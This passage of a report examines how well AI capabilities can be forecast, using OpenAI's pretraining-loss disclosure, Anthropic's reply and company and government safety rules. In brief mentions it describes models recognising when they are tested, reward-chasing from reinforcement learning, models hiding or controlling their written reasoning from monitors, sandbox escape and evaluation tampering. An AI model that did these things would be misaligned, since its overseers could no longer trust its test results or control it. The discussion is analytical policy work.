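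| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | Fine-tuning cost, as a share of training compute | Cost of running the model, compared with before |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chain-of-thought prompting | More than 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 times |
| Toolformer | More than 20 on facts, math and questions about time | About 0.1% | No change |
| A second model that picks the best of 100 answers | More than 26 on a math benchmark | About 0.05% | 200 times |
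| Fine-tuning to follow instructions (InstructGPT) | More than 3,900 at following instructions, none on many other tests | About 0.31% | No change |

Most of the enhancements that Davidson and colleagues surveyed improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some improved it more than a twentyfold increase would. Fine-tuning is cheap enough that many people besides the original developer can afford to improve a model. However, Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and had little confidence in any single estimate. Many of the figures are lower bounds, because the researchers knew only that an enhanced model had beaten a particular larger one. The gains are also often specific to one kind of task, whereas more training compute tends to help on most tasks.

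More recent results, such as the higher SWE-bench Verified score Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached with a better scaffold, suggest that large gains are still possible. In 2026, AISI gave Mythos Preview up to 100 million tokens per attempt at a simulated attack, and the model kept getting further as the token budget grew. AISI expects a larger budget would have helped more. This result can't be converted into a compute-equivalent gain, but it means a tester with a small token budget would have underestimated the model.

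Some gains first found after training are now part of training. OpenAI trains its o-series models with reinforcement learning on chains of thought, so they normally reason step by step, which users once had to prompt models to do. A forecaster who accounts for planned post-training would therefore already include the gain from step-by-step reasoning, and would need to add a margin only for methods not yet invented.

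### Which surprises a forecast could have caught

An ability that nobody has thought to test cannot appear in a forecast. Clear examples are hard to find. A forecast for o3 could have included locating photographs, because OpenAI had tested an earlier model for that ability. A developer can make its forecasts more complete by watching what people try with its existing models. In 2023, OpenAI let more than a thousand testers use GPT-4 with images for three months and studied a sample of their requests. A fifth of the requests asked for general descriptions or explanations of an image, and OpenAI's examples include the question "where is this?"

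A forecast made before training is most useful for a known ability that may arrive early, as Mythos Preview's hacking skills did. Forecasters knew what to measure and had a trend to extend, although AISI's trend turned out to be too slow. Before training the model, a developer could have forecast a range for its hacking scores and chosen security partners in case it reached the top of that range. The forecast would have needed a harder test than Anthropic's own hacking exercises, which Rathod reports Mythos Preview had saturated. A correct forecast of nearly 100% on those exercises would have given no warning of the model's real-world abilities.

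Forecasters can't predict techniques that bring out new abilities, as chain-of-thought prompting did, but they can allow for them. In the invented HumanEval example with k = 0.2, the forecast for GPT-4's typical pass rate was 61%. A later technique that had the same effect as five times as much training compute would raise it to 69%, and one equivalent to twenty times as much would raise it to 76%. Davidson and colleagues therefore propose a "safety buffer", in which developers start protective measures at a level of ability below the one currently considered dangerous. If a pass rate of 75% were dangerous in the example, a developer with a twentyfold buffer would apply safeguards to a model that scored 61%.

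Choosing the size of the buffer is difficult. A twentyfold buffer would have been too small for chain-of-thought prompting on GSM8K if the rough estimate of fortyfold is right, and far too small for fine-tuning to follow instructions. A buffer large enough for every enhancement in the survey would apply to so many harmless models that developers would be reluctant to use it.

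## OpenAI's loss curve and the capabilities it did not foretell

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5. Companies usually guard such figures as trade secrets, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. The figures let outsiders compare loss with capabilities across a series of frontier models. Pachocki made that comparison himself and used it to argue that developers should agree on common limits.

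### Which abilities appeared at which loss

Pachocki reports log-perplexity, which is the same as loss. OpenAI measures it for the base model (after pretraining but before post-training) on a fixed sample of its own code that it keeps out of training. The table combines figures from the post with some that Free Press Journal reports from it. The middle column converts each loss L into e^−L, the typical probability that the model gives to the correct next token.

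| Loss | Typical probability of the correct token | What Pachocki connects with it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| About 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5, fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4, productive use of chain-of-thought reasoning |
| Below 0.80 | Above 45% | "Transformative" abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 47% | Answers to open mathematics problems |
| 0.70 to 0.68 | About 50% | Further abilities, not yet known |

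The mathematics case is the most informative because OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for more than a year. Free Press Journal reports that the breakthroughs began after OpenAI upgraded to a model at about 0.76 on the loss curve. Answers to long-standing questions then arrived one after another in a single Slack thread. A forecaster who had watched the earlier models fail would have had little to extrapolate from. But new models usually differ from their predecessors in more than loss. OpenAI may also have changed the post-training, the tools or the time spent on each problem, and a loss figure can't separate those effects.

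The threshold for cybersecurity is looser than the table suggests. Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's chart as showing that GPT-5.5 has about the same loss as GPT-4.5, 0.876. Yet GPT-5.5, like Anthropic's Mythos Preview, had already beaten the trend in hacking skills that the UK's AI Security Institute was tracking. So strong hacking ability appeared at OpenAI well before the loss fell below 0.8. Pachocki may mean something stronger by "transformative", but there is no test for it.

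Pachocki describes these abilities as latent, meaning that pretraining puts them in the model and later techniques bring them out. He does not claim that anyone predicted where on the curve they would appear. Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had, and outsiders could not have been expected to, since OpenAI had kept the vertical axis private.

Yudkowsky's remark is too strong as a claim about loss in general. *GPT-4 Predictions* converted a forecast loss into a score on MMLU, and Meta did something similar for ARC Challenge before it trained its largest Llama 3 model. But both forecasts were for tests that smaller models could already partly pass, and both used those models' results to relate loss to score. There were no partial scores on open mathematics problems to fit a curve to.

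### The abilities expected between 0.70 and 0.68

Pachocki expects further transformative abilities once models reach a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, though he can't name them. Free Press Journal reports that he also says OpenAI may not be testing for them.

This is closer to a capability forecast than his account of the past, since it looks ahead and gives a measurable condition, but it doesn't specify which abilities to check for. Almost any impressive new ability would confirm it, and if none turned up, OpenAI could reasonably reply that nobody had run the right test. A usable version would list possible abilities, with a probability and a test for each. OpenAI might say, for example, that there is a 60% chance that a model at 0.69 will complete a particular simulated network attack in at least half of its attempts. The list would still miss abilities that nobody thought of, but it would show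 how much OpenAI's staff can foresee about the abilities they did think of.

The window is harder to interpret because the floor on the loss is unknown. If the floor is 0.60, a model that goes from 0.76 to 0.69 closes 44% of its distance to the floor. If the floor is 0.30, the same step closes only 15%. Pachocki expects small falls near the floor to bring larger leaps in intelligence, according to Mint, but he can't say how near OpenAI is to it.

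### The change of pace in 2026

Two days after the post, METR published an analysis of the figures, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), which describes the data as covering 13 models. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham plotted loss against release date and fitted two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint, leaving out an unreleased internal model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

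The difference is large enough to change what a forecaster should expect within a single development cycle.

| Fall in loss | Time at 0.022 a year | Time at 0.156 a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.10 | About four and a half years | About eight months |
| 0.06 (from 0.76 to 0.70) | Two years and nine months | Just under five months |
| 0.02 (from 0.70 to 0.68) | Eleven months | Seven weeks |

Someone who extended the old line in January 2026 would have expected the loss to fall by about 0.02 over the year. An experienced outsider could have made that mistake even with perfect data, because the earlier points show no sign of the break.

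The faster rate also makes it harder to see an ability coming. Suppose a company releases a model from a new pretraining run every four months. At the old rate, the loss drops by about 0.007 each time, so two or three successive models would land between 0.70 and 0.68. At the new rate, it drops by about 0.05 each time, so one model could be above that window and the next below it. Testers would then have no finished model that might show the first signs of a new ability. They could examine copies saved as the loss passed through the window, but only if the developer had planned for it.

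How long the faster rate will last depends on what caused it. According to Free Press Journal, OpenAI attributes the acceleration mainly to long-term investment in research and compute and only partly to automation, although the company says AI made meaningful contributions to the design of its latest models.

A LessWrong user, gw (2026), gives a more detailed account along the same lines in *gw's Shortform*. OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years. Then its president, Greg Brockman, described a model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. By then OpenAI also had far more compute than its earlier pretraining runs had used, so it could train several larger models in quick succession. gw doesn't claim certainty, but calls this the hypothesis to beat and criticizes METR for leaving it out.

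If gw is right, the steep line reflects a company catching up, and extending it will overestimate how fast the loss will fall over the next few years. From GPT-3.5 to the model at 0.76, the loss fell by 0.23 in about four years, or roughly 0.06 a year. At that rate a fall of 0.1 takes a little under two years, which may be a better guess than either row of METR's fit. The steep line has to flatten eventually in any case, because it would go from 0.76 to zero in less than five years, and no model can predict code perfectly.

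Pachocki expects a push in the other direction. He notes that simple ideas in deep learning have often gone unnoticed for years, and suggests that AI researchers could find many of them at once, leading to a burst of advances in pretraining "as soon as 2027". The two accounts can't be distinguished from the published curve, because a backlog of human research and the first effects of automation would both make the line steeper in 2026.

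### A limit based on loss

Pachocki proposes that developers commit to common limits, "based on perplexity and other measurements", and stay within them until their ability to understand and monitor AI behavior reaches a concrete milestone. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) quotes his example of a milestone, a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehavior. He wants an industry standard that sets a first limit and the conditions for passing it, and later a framework for successive limits.

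His reason is that he expects today's methods of checking models to get worse. Models increasingly recognize when someone is evaluating or training them, so their behavior in a test is weaker evidence of their behavior elsewhere. He thinks AI will probably help with monitoring too, but not fast enough to match the potential acceleration in pretraining. He also asks developers to agree, before first using such a model, on how to test it and how to attack their own safety case for it (a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use).

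Loss is useful for setting such a limit because a developer can forecast it, as OpenAI did for GPT-4. A company bound by a limit of 0.70 could train a series of small models, estimate the final loss of the planned run, and shrink or postpone the run if the estimate fell below the limit, at 0.66 for example. It could also watch the loss during training and stop at the limit. Forecasts of hacking or mathematics scores are not yet good enough to use that way.

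A limit on compute is even easier to check in advance, but it allows more capable models as developers learn to get more from each operation. According to IT之家, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations in training, and many used far fewer. By Epoch AI's estimate, 10^26 operations is less than five times what OpenAI used to train GPT-4 in 2022. A limit on loss would take into account gains in efficiency as well as size.

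Someone still has to choose the loss at which to pause, though, and that brings back the question the measure was supposed to avoid, which is what abilities will appear at a given loss. To pause just before the new cyber and mathematics abilities arrived, developers would have needed to know in 2025 that these would appear near 0.8, and nobody did. Pachocki would in effect base the pause on the state of monitoring instead of on a predicted danger. That makes sense if a lower loss reliably brings more surprising abilities, but much less sense if surprises come as often from post-training.

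OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the post "the most important thing OpenAI has published in awhile". METR's Ajeya Cotra wrote that perplexity was a natural metric to track and build limits around. But PYMNTS noted that Pachocki had not set a first limit or a date, and The Vanguard USA found no report of another developer agreeing to the plan.

### Anthropic's reply

On 30 November, Mowshowitz called on Anthropic and the other frontier developers to publish their own figures. On 4 December, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, released the loss curve for successive generations of Claude. He welcomed OpenAI's disclosure and considered loss useful for forecasting a model's strength, but objected to using it alone as a limit.

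His first reason is that the gains from reinforcement learning don't show up in the loss. IT之家 reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 3.6 Sonnet and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the version of Epoch AI's capability index that Anthropic uses internally. He found the same pattern in OpenAI's models.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's version of the index |
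| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the stronger model. The table also gives Pachocki some support. Of the two models that don't reason at length before answering, GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, the one with the lower loss scored ten points higher. Loss may be a fair guide to strength among models with similar post-training, which is roughly the use Kaplan endorses.

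Kaplan's second objection is Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being reliable once people have a reason to manipulate it. A developer subject to a loss limit could look for ways to make a capable model score badly. Ivanov gives an extreme example in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, a model that never writes the letter Z. It gives zero probability to any token containing Z, and since −ln 0 is infinite, its loss on ordinary text is infinite however capable it is. An auditor would catch that trick, but subtler versions may exist. A developer might also do less pretraining and add more text prediction to a later stage that the limit doesn't cover.

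The third objection is that developers who can't lower the loss will probably spend more on reinforcement learning, where Kaplan warns that badly designed tasks can directly teach a model to chase scores or pursue goals its developers didn't intend. Anthropic's recent system cards give him some evidence that larger pretrained models behave better. An automated score for misaligned behavior fell with model size, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan cautions that greater awareness of being tested complicates these results. The four models also differ in ways other than size, so they only weakly support a general rule.

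In place of a single threshold, Kaplan wants developers to combine several measures:

- benchmarks of finished models, such as Epoch AI's index
- direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring
- tracking of how much AI speeds up AI research
- outside auditors who work inside the company
- a waiting period before a company uses a new frontier model internally to develop the next one

Pachocki also wants "other measurements" alongside loss, so his larger difference with Kaplan is in timing. A company can estimate its next model's loss before training it, while the first two of Kaplan's measures and the waiting period apply only to a model that already exists. Kaplan's approach therefore gives less early warning, but it measures what people are worried about.

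They also differ on monitoring. Kaplan grants that stronger pretrained models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, and that Claude Mythos 5.1 is better than earlier models at controlling what its written reasoning contains when told to. He still thinks monitors can catch specific kinds of misconduct, such as escaping from a restricted test environment or tampering with an evaluation, if developers strengthen the independent monitoring models in proportion.

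### How much models improve at the same loss

OpenAI's loss curve supports Kaplan's first objection. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differed little in loss, though they came out almost three years apart. He concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models, with GPT-4.5 as the exception, and that pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3.

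Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four capability metrics it studied, and attributes it to reasoning models. In a LessWrong comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist adds that the slope of Epoch AI's index roughly doubled in mid-to-late 2024, and that OpenAI's models account for the change. OpenAI's loss was then falling at the slow rate, so anyone watching only the loss would have missed this first acceleration. METR's breakpoint comes more than a year later.

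The same comment describes a similar break for Anthropic in late 2025 and raises the possibility that the gain from reinforcement learning simply arrived later there. If so, each company's index would have sped up once, because of a gain that its pretraining loss doesn't measure.

GPT-4 could already use written reasoning productively, which Pachocki says led OpenAI to develop reasoning models. In his view, o1 and o3 brought out abilities that were latent at a loss of about 0.90. That may well be true, but it does not help a forecaster much. Someone who knew in 2023 that GPT-4's loss was 0.91 could not have worked out that a model with nearly the same loss would reach 149 on the index two years later. The claim is also hard to test in advance, because a latent ability becomes visible only after somebody finds the technique that draws it out.

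Ivanov tried to measure the size of the effect in open-weight models, whose parameters the developers publish so that anyone can run them. He took 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with between 8 billion and 1 trillion parameters. He calculated the loss of each model's base version and fitted the following formula to the scores on Epoch AI's index:

score ≈ u − vL + 6.9t

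L is the base model's loss, t is the release date in years, and u and v are constants fitted to the data. The last term means that, among models with the same loss, those released a year later scored 6.9 points higher. That is 52% of the 13.3 points a year by which the best open-weight models improved over the same era, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% to 75%.

If the result carried over to the leading closed models, a binding limit on loss would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov says this is far from certain, and adds that halving the rate might still be worthwhile. There are two reasons to think a limit would slow progress by less than half. Developers who couldn't lower the loss would move money and staff into post-training, so the 6.9 points might grow. And at OpenAI between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, when the loss hardly moved, evidently much more than half of the progress came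 from other sources.

The formula explains about 90% of the variation in scores, which suggests that loss and release date together are a reasonable basis for forecasting an average over many tests. But Ivanov fitted the formula to models whose scores he already had, so this was a backtest. Nobody could have used even an accurate average to predict when models would begin to solve open mathematics problems.

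### Whether the figures are comparable

Microsoft's AI chief objected that different laboratories' scores are not directly comparable, PYMNTS reports. One reason is the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Loss is an average per token, so an equally good model tends to have a higher loss if its tokenizer cuts the same text into fewer, longer tokens. Mowshowitz relays a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for changing its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

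A small difference between tokenizers would matter. Suppose GPT-4o's tokenizer split a file into 1,000 tokens, for a total loss of 904 and an average of 0.904. If GPT-4's tokenizer had split the same file into 1,050 tokens, the same total would average 0.861. GPT-4o's improvement on GPT-4's 0.91 would then be about 0.05 instead of 0.006, and larger than GPT-4.5's whole improvement on the published scale. Such an error would make the curve before 2026 look flatter than it was, but it would not produce a steep fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed its tokenizer again then. The usual remedy is to divide the total loss by the number of characters, which doesn't depend on the tokenizer. Ivanov normalized his figures for this reason.

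The test text is harder to standardize. *Paloma* (Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) criticized reporting one perplexity figure for a large mixed pool of text, and introduced a benchmark that measures how well a model fits each of 546 separate domains. A model trained heavily on code will do well on OpenAI's test, and one trained heavily on legal documents will do worse, whatever their overall strength. A low loss also doesn't prove that a model's answers are accurate, an objection that Google DeepMind researchers raised, according to PYMNTS. A model that predicts text well has to predict the false things people commonly write as well as the true ones.

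Even OpenAI's own figures for GPT-4 differ. Its 2023 report gave about 1.2 bits per word on internal code, which is 0.83 in the units used here, while the new post gives 0.91. The test code has probably changed, or "word" and "token" mean different things in the two documents. The gap of 0.08 is as large as the one between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the new scale.

Mowshowitz doesn't think companies need to solve this at once. He argues that the path of the loss within one family of models matters most at first, and each company can publish that using its own test. That would reveal an acceleration like OpenAI's, but a limit that binds several companies would need a common text. Pachocki believes developers can find transferable ways to compare base models once they agree to be open about them. Ivanov's work suggests one method, which is to test every model on text that appeared after developers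 had finished collecting training data for all of them.

Toby Ord, an Oxford researcher who writes about AI and compute, worries that the shape of the curve could be an artefact of measurement, according to Mowshowitz, who thinks this unlikely. OpenAI admits that its held-out sample is small. That may not be the main problem, since every model was tested on the same code and an unusually hard file would raise all the losses together.

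Ord's more specific criticism is about using code to measure loss. Recent models train with more emphasis on code, so their loss on code could fall quickly while their grasp of other text improved at the old rate. Ivanov's data partly addresses this. He measured loss on code, web text and miscellaneous data, found that the three correlated strongly across models, and got about the same 52% with each. But his models ranged from 8 billion to a trillion parameters, and larger models tend to be better at everything, which by itself produces a strong correlation. One company's shift in emphasis in early 2026 could still change its loss curve for code without showing up in his sample.

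OpenAI could settle most of this without training anything, by testing on recent text other than code the base models it has already measured, and publishing the loss per character. If that curve also turned sharply downward in February 2026, Ord's explanation would be hard to defend. If it kept to the old slope, the 2026 figures would mainly reflect better prediction of code, and the window at 0.68 to 0.70 would be a weaker guide to new abilities in other fields.

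## What company policies and laws ask developers to predict

Developers can forecast the loss of a planned run and sometimes a benchmark score, but almost no company policy or law requires them to. Most deal with models that already exist. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of company policies, finds that developers typically plan to test for dangerous abilities during training, before deployment and after it. A developer can run all of these tests without first writing down what it expects to find.

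Some rules require developers to make predictions, but usually about the size of a training run or the risk it might create. The closest things to a capability forecast are an estimate of future risk levels, which the European Union's code of practice calls for, and a clause in an early OpenAI policy.

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy ties the protections around a model to what the model can do. The October 2024 version required staff to assess a new model fully if it was notably more capable than the last one they had assessed. A fourfold increase in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) was enough to meet this condition. The assessment included an informal forecast of how likely further training and better elicitation were to raise the test results before the next full round of tests.

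These forecasts concerned a model that Anthropic had already trained, at least in part. Suppose a model scores 30% on a test where 50% would mark a dangerous level. Staff would have estimated the chance that the model could reach 50% by the next round of testing. This estimate makes sense because people keep finding better ways to use a finished model. But the policy did not specify a format for the forecasts or require a later check of whether they had been right.

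Anthropic had also promised to pause training if its safeguards fell behind. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original policy, which "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" of more powerful models in that case. A company can keep such a promise only if it notices the problem in time, through either a forecast or frequent tests, and Anthropic relied mainly on tests.

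Version 3.0, from February 2026, no longer contains the promise to pause. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, picks out three commitments that he thinks matter most:

- a Risk Report every three to six months
- a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets out the company's plans for safeguards
- points at which senior executives, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust can veto a large advance in capability

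The Risk Reports cover facts about the models, threats, evidence, safeguards and reviews of past decisions. Anthropic could use those reviews to compare its earlier expectations with the results, but according to Mowshowitz, the policy doesn't require it to record any expectations beforehand.

Such a comparison would be hard because a forecast that the next model will stay below a threshold is difficult to score if the threshold changes. According to its table of contents, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers changes since the previous report to two thresholds, one for automating AI research and one for developing new biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic also lists among the report's limitations that relevant capabilities "might change suddenly with scale".

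People can disagree about whether a model has crossed even a fixed threshold. METR had access to a private version of the report and a large amount of unpublished data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. If a well-informed reviewer cannot be sure whether a finished model has crossed a threshold, nobody could say with confidence whether a forecast about crossing it was correct.

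Anthropic publishes dated predictions about its own safeguards. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* includes a goal from February 2026 to build, by 1 January 2027, an internal system that finds ways around its chemical and biological safeguards at least as well as all the participants in its public bug bounty combined. Anthropic stated "moderate confidence" but gave no numerical probability, and said how it would check the result. It completed the goal on 6 October, almost three months early, and reported this on 19 October, having judged the result itself. The same format would allow a prediction of the next Claude model's hacking score.

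### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has the same purpose as Anthropic's policy, and its December 2023 draft tied some duties to forecasts. OpenAI promised to strengthen its security once a model reached, or was forecast to reach, a high level of risk. It made a similar promise about safeguards at the critical level, the highest of four. It also planned to study how dangerous abilities grow with scale, so that it would have time to prepare.

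OpenAI's clause was stronger than Anthropic's in one respect, because a forecast alone was enough to trigger action. But OpenAI did not say who would make the forecast, in what form or on what evidence. Nobody outside the company would have known if it had never forecast a high level.

The draft was more specific about testing. According to *OpenAI preparedness framework*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, OpenAI would test for dangerous abilities at least every time effective training compute doubled. Anthropic's interval was a fourfold increase. *A brief assessment of OpenAI's preparedness framework* prefers the shorter interval because earlier research had found that in-context learning, the ability to learn a task from examples in the prompt, developed fully over a fivefold increase. An ability that developed a little faster could go from absent to fully formed between two of Anthropic's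 tests.

Choosing a testing interval amounts to a rough forecast that no ability will go from harmless to dangerous between one test and the next. The length of the interval matters most for abilities that appear abruptly. It matters little for smooth trends, such as the invented HumanEval example with k = 0.2, where the typical pass rate rises from 52% to 61% over a fourfold increase in compute and from 56% to 61% over a doubling.

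The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) ties the company's main duties to the capability thresholds a model has reached. During development and before deployment, OpenAI tests for dangerous abilities in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches the High threshold needs safeguards before release. If a model reaches the Critical threshold, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet the Critical standard.

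OpenAI's definition of Critical self-improvement has two indicators, and either one is enough to meet it. The "leading indicator" is an AI agent that does research better than any human. The "lagging indicator" is AI producing a generational improvement in models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and continuing to do so for several months. OpenAI therefore would not have to wait for months of very fast progress, but it would still be observing the leading indicator in an existing system.

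OpenAI applied the cybersecurity rule in August 2026. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI determined on 7 August that its Astra model might have Critical hacking abilities. It then extended its strictest monitoring to all use of Astra with tools. Many workloads stayed paused while staff moved them to more secure systems. OpenAI acted on evidence from a model it was already running.

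OpenAI also held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it did smaller training runs and evaluations. This resembles the GPT-4 method, in which small runs gave a preview of the large one. But OpenAI said it did this to assess the model's behavior, check safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment, meaning that the model acts as its developers intend. It gave no figure for how capable the model would be after the large run. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported at the time that OpenAI was preparing another version of the framework.

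### Safety cases before reinforcement learning

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It describes full safety cases, like those used in aviation and nuclear power, as a long-term goal. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines do not cover deployment. They also don't cover pretraining, the stage for which OpenAI can predict the loss.

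The approval process is demanding. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜淑情 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes its steps:

1. The training team writes the safety case, covering the model's alignment, the sandbox (the restricted environment in which it runs) and the monitoring.
2. A member of another team writes a dissent that looks for holes in the case, and the training team responds.
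3. A research executive, the head of safety and the chief scientist review the case, and any one of them can veto the run.
4. If staff leave a priority alert unanswered during the run, training pauses automatically.

Mowshowitz lists the headings of the guidelines in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, and none of them is a capability forecast. He calls the dissent a "pre-mortem", an exercise in which people imagine that a project has failed and work out why. A good dissent might well include a prediction about the model's abilities, but its author can leave one out.

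Yet the argument about the sandbox depends on such a prediction. A sandbox that holds a model today may not hold it after another month of reinforcement learning, so anyone who claims that it will last for the whole run is assuming a limit on how good the model will become at escaping. OpenAI recommends attacking the sandbox with checkpoints from its frontier training runs, but the model may become stronger than those checkpoints as training continues. The team could write down the limit it is assuming and compare each new checkpoint against it. It could estimate the limit by fitting a curve to the early part of the run, as Khatri and colleagues did for mathematics problems. The same record could also include the predictions that OpenAI promised in 2023 to register before large training runs.

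OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, describes reviews at three stages. In the research stage, OpenAI trains and tests the model in a sandbox. In the second, employees use it for practical work, and in the third, the company offers it to outsiders. Staff evaluate the model and its safeguards at each stage, and the model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next. OpenAI bases the review on evidence about the existing model, so it can approve a model whose abilities nobody predicted, provided the safeguards are good enough.

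Two days earlier, OpenAI had signed agreements with four outside organizations, including METR and Apollo Research. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that assessors may see checkpoints, training data and internal documents, depending on what each assessment needs. Apollo will examine four claims about whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, none of which is about how capable the next model will be. But assessors with this access could hold a sealed capability forecast and check it later.

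### The Seoul commitments and the 2023 US order

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to assess the risks of their models "as appropriate, before and during training". Before training there is no model to test, so an assessment at that stage has to rest on a prediction of what the model will be able to do. The companies did not promise to write that prediction down, and "as appropriate" lets each company decide whether to assess risks before training at all.

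The signatories also agreed to develop a model further only if they judged that the remaining risks would stay below thresholds they had set, which also requires some prediction. They agreed to publish how they carry out the commitments, except where this would increase risk or reveal commercially sensitive information to a disproportionate degree, and to share the more sensitive details with trusted bodies such as their home governments. The commitments are voluntary, with no penalty for breaking them.

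In the United States, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required more notice of training runs but no capability forecasts. Companies had to tell the federal government about current and planned training of models using more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. They also had to report their security measures and safety test results. Officials would have known that a large run was coming, but would have learned what the model could do only from the later test results.

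In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed requiring companies to report every quarter on training they planned for the next six months. President Trump revoked the executive order behind the proposal on 20 January 2025, before the rule became final.

### The European Union's rules

Article 52 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to notify the European Commission within two weeks after a model meets the condition for "high-impact capabilities", or after they learn that it will. The law presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training takes more than 10^25 operations. OpenAI probably used about twice that many to train GPT-4.

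The lawmakers reasoned that companies reserve computing capacity well ahead, so they can know before training ends whether a run will cross the threshold. The duty therefore requires only a forecast of compute, which developers can make accurately. A developer may also argue in its notification that the model will not pose the risks the law is concerned with, despite its size. That argument could include a capability forecast, but only from a developer who expects the model not to pose those risks.

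The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drew up and the European Commission published in July 2025, comes closest to requiring a capability forecast. Companies that sign its safety chapter define tiers of risk, often in terms of what a model can do. They then estimate when they will build a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and must explain their assumptions and uncertainties. Between full risk assessments, they run lighter tests at points they choose in advance, such as when training reaches a given amount of compute.

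For example, a company might estimate a 30% chance of reaching its top cybersecurity tier by the end of 2026 and a 70% chance by the end of 2027. Someone could score this forecast of abilities once those dates pass. Unlike a forecast for a particular training run, it covers whatever models the company builds in the meantime, but only the abilities that the tiers describe.

The Commission's AI Office sees the full document, while the public may see only a summary. OpenAI's summary is its *Frontier Governance Framework* from May 2026, which also serves as the company's framework under California law. It describes three tiers of hacking ability but gives no date by which OpenAI expects a model to reach the third. The description of that tier uses almost the same words as the Critical threshold in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. In August, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached that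 threshold. Outsiders can't tell whether the company expected this in May.

The summary does show that OpenAI decides in advance which evaluation scores it will treat as signs that a model may have reached a new tier. It runs the evaluations before deployment and compares the results with those levels. It also treats the result of a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what the model can do. Setting the levels beforehand removes one way of explaining away a bad result. A forecast would also include the score OpenAI expected, and comparing that with the actual score would show how well the company understands its own training.

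The code has no penalty for a wrong estimate. Signatories have to review their frameworks at least once a year, so they would normally replace an outdated estimate.

### American state laws

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers who have used, or intend to use, more than 10^26 operations to train a model. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have the most duties. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and, by the time they release a new model, a report that summarizes their risk assessments. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from using models internally.

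This law requires a developer to predict only its own compute, because planned compute determines whether the law applies. That prediction may be less informative than it used to be, since Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with less compute than the limit.

California also forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts statements made reasonably and in good faith. A company would probably not violate this rule by publishing an honest forecast that turned out to be wrong, although its lawyers might still advise against publishing forecasts.

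New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also mainly requires companies to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Mowshowitz writes that the two states turned the idea of a company safety framework into law. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* groups both laws with Illinois's SB 315 as transparency measures that Anthropic supported. Such rules make companies disclose what they have found and how they manage it.

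### Amodei's principles

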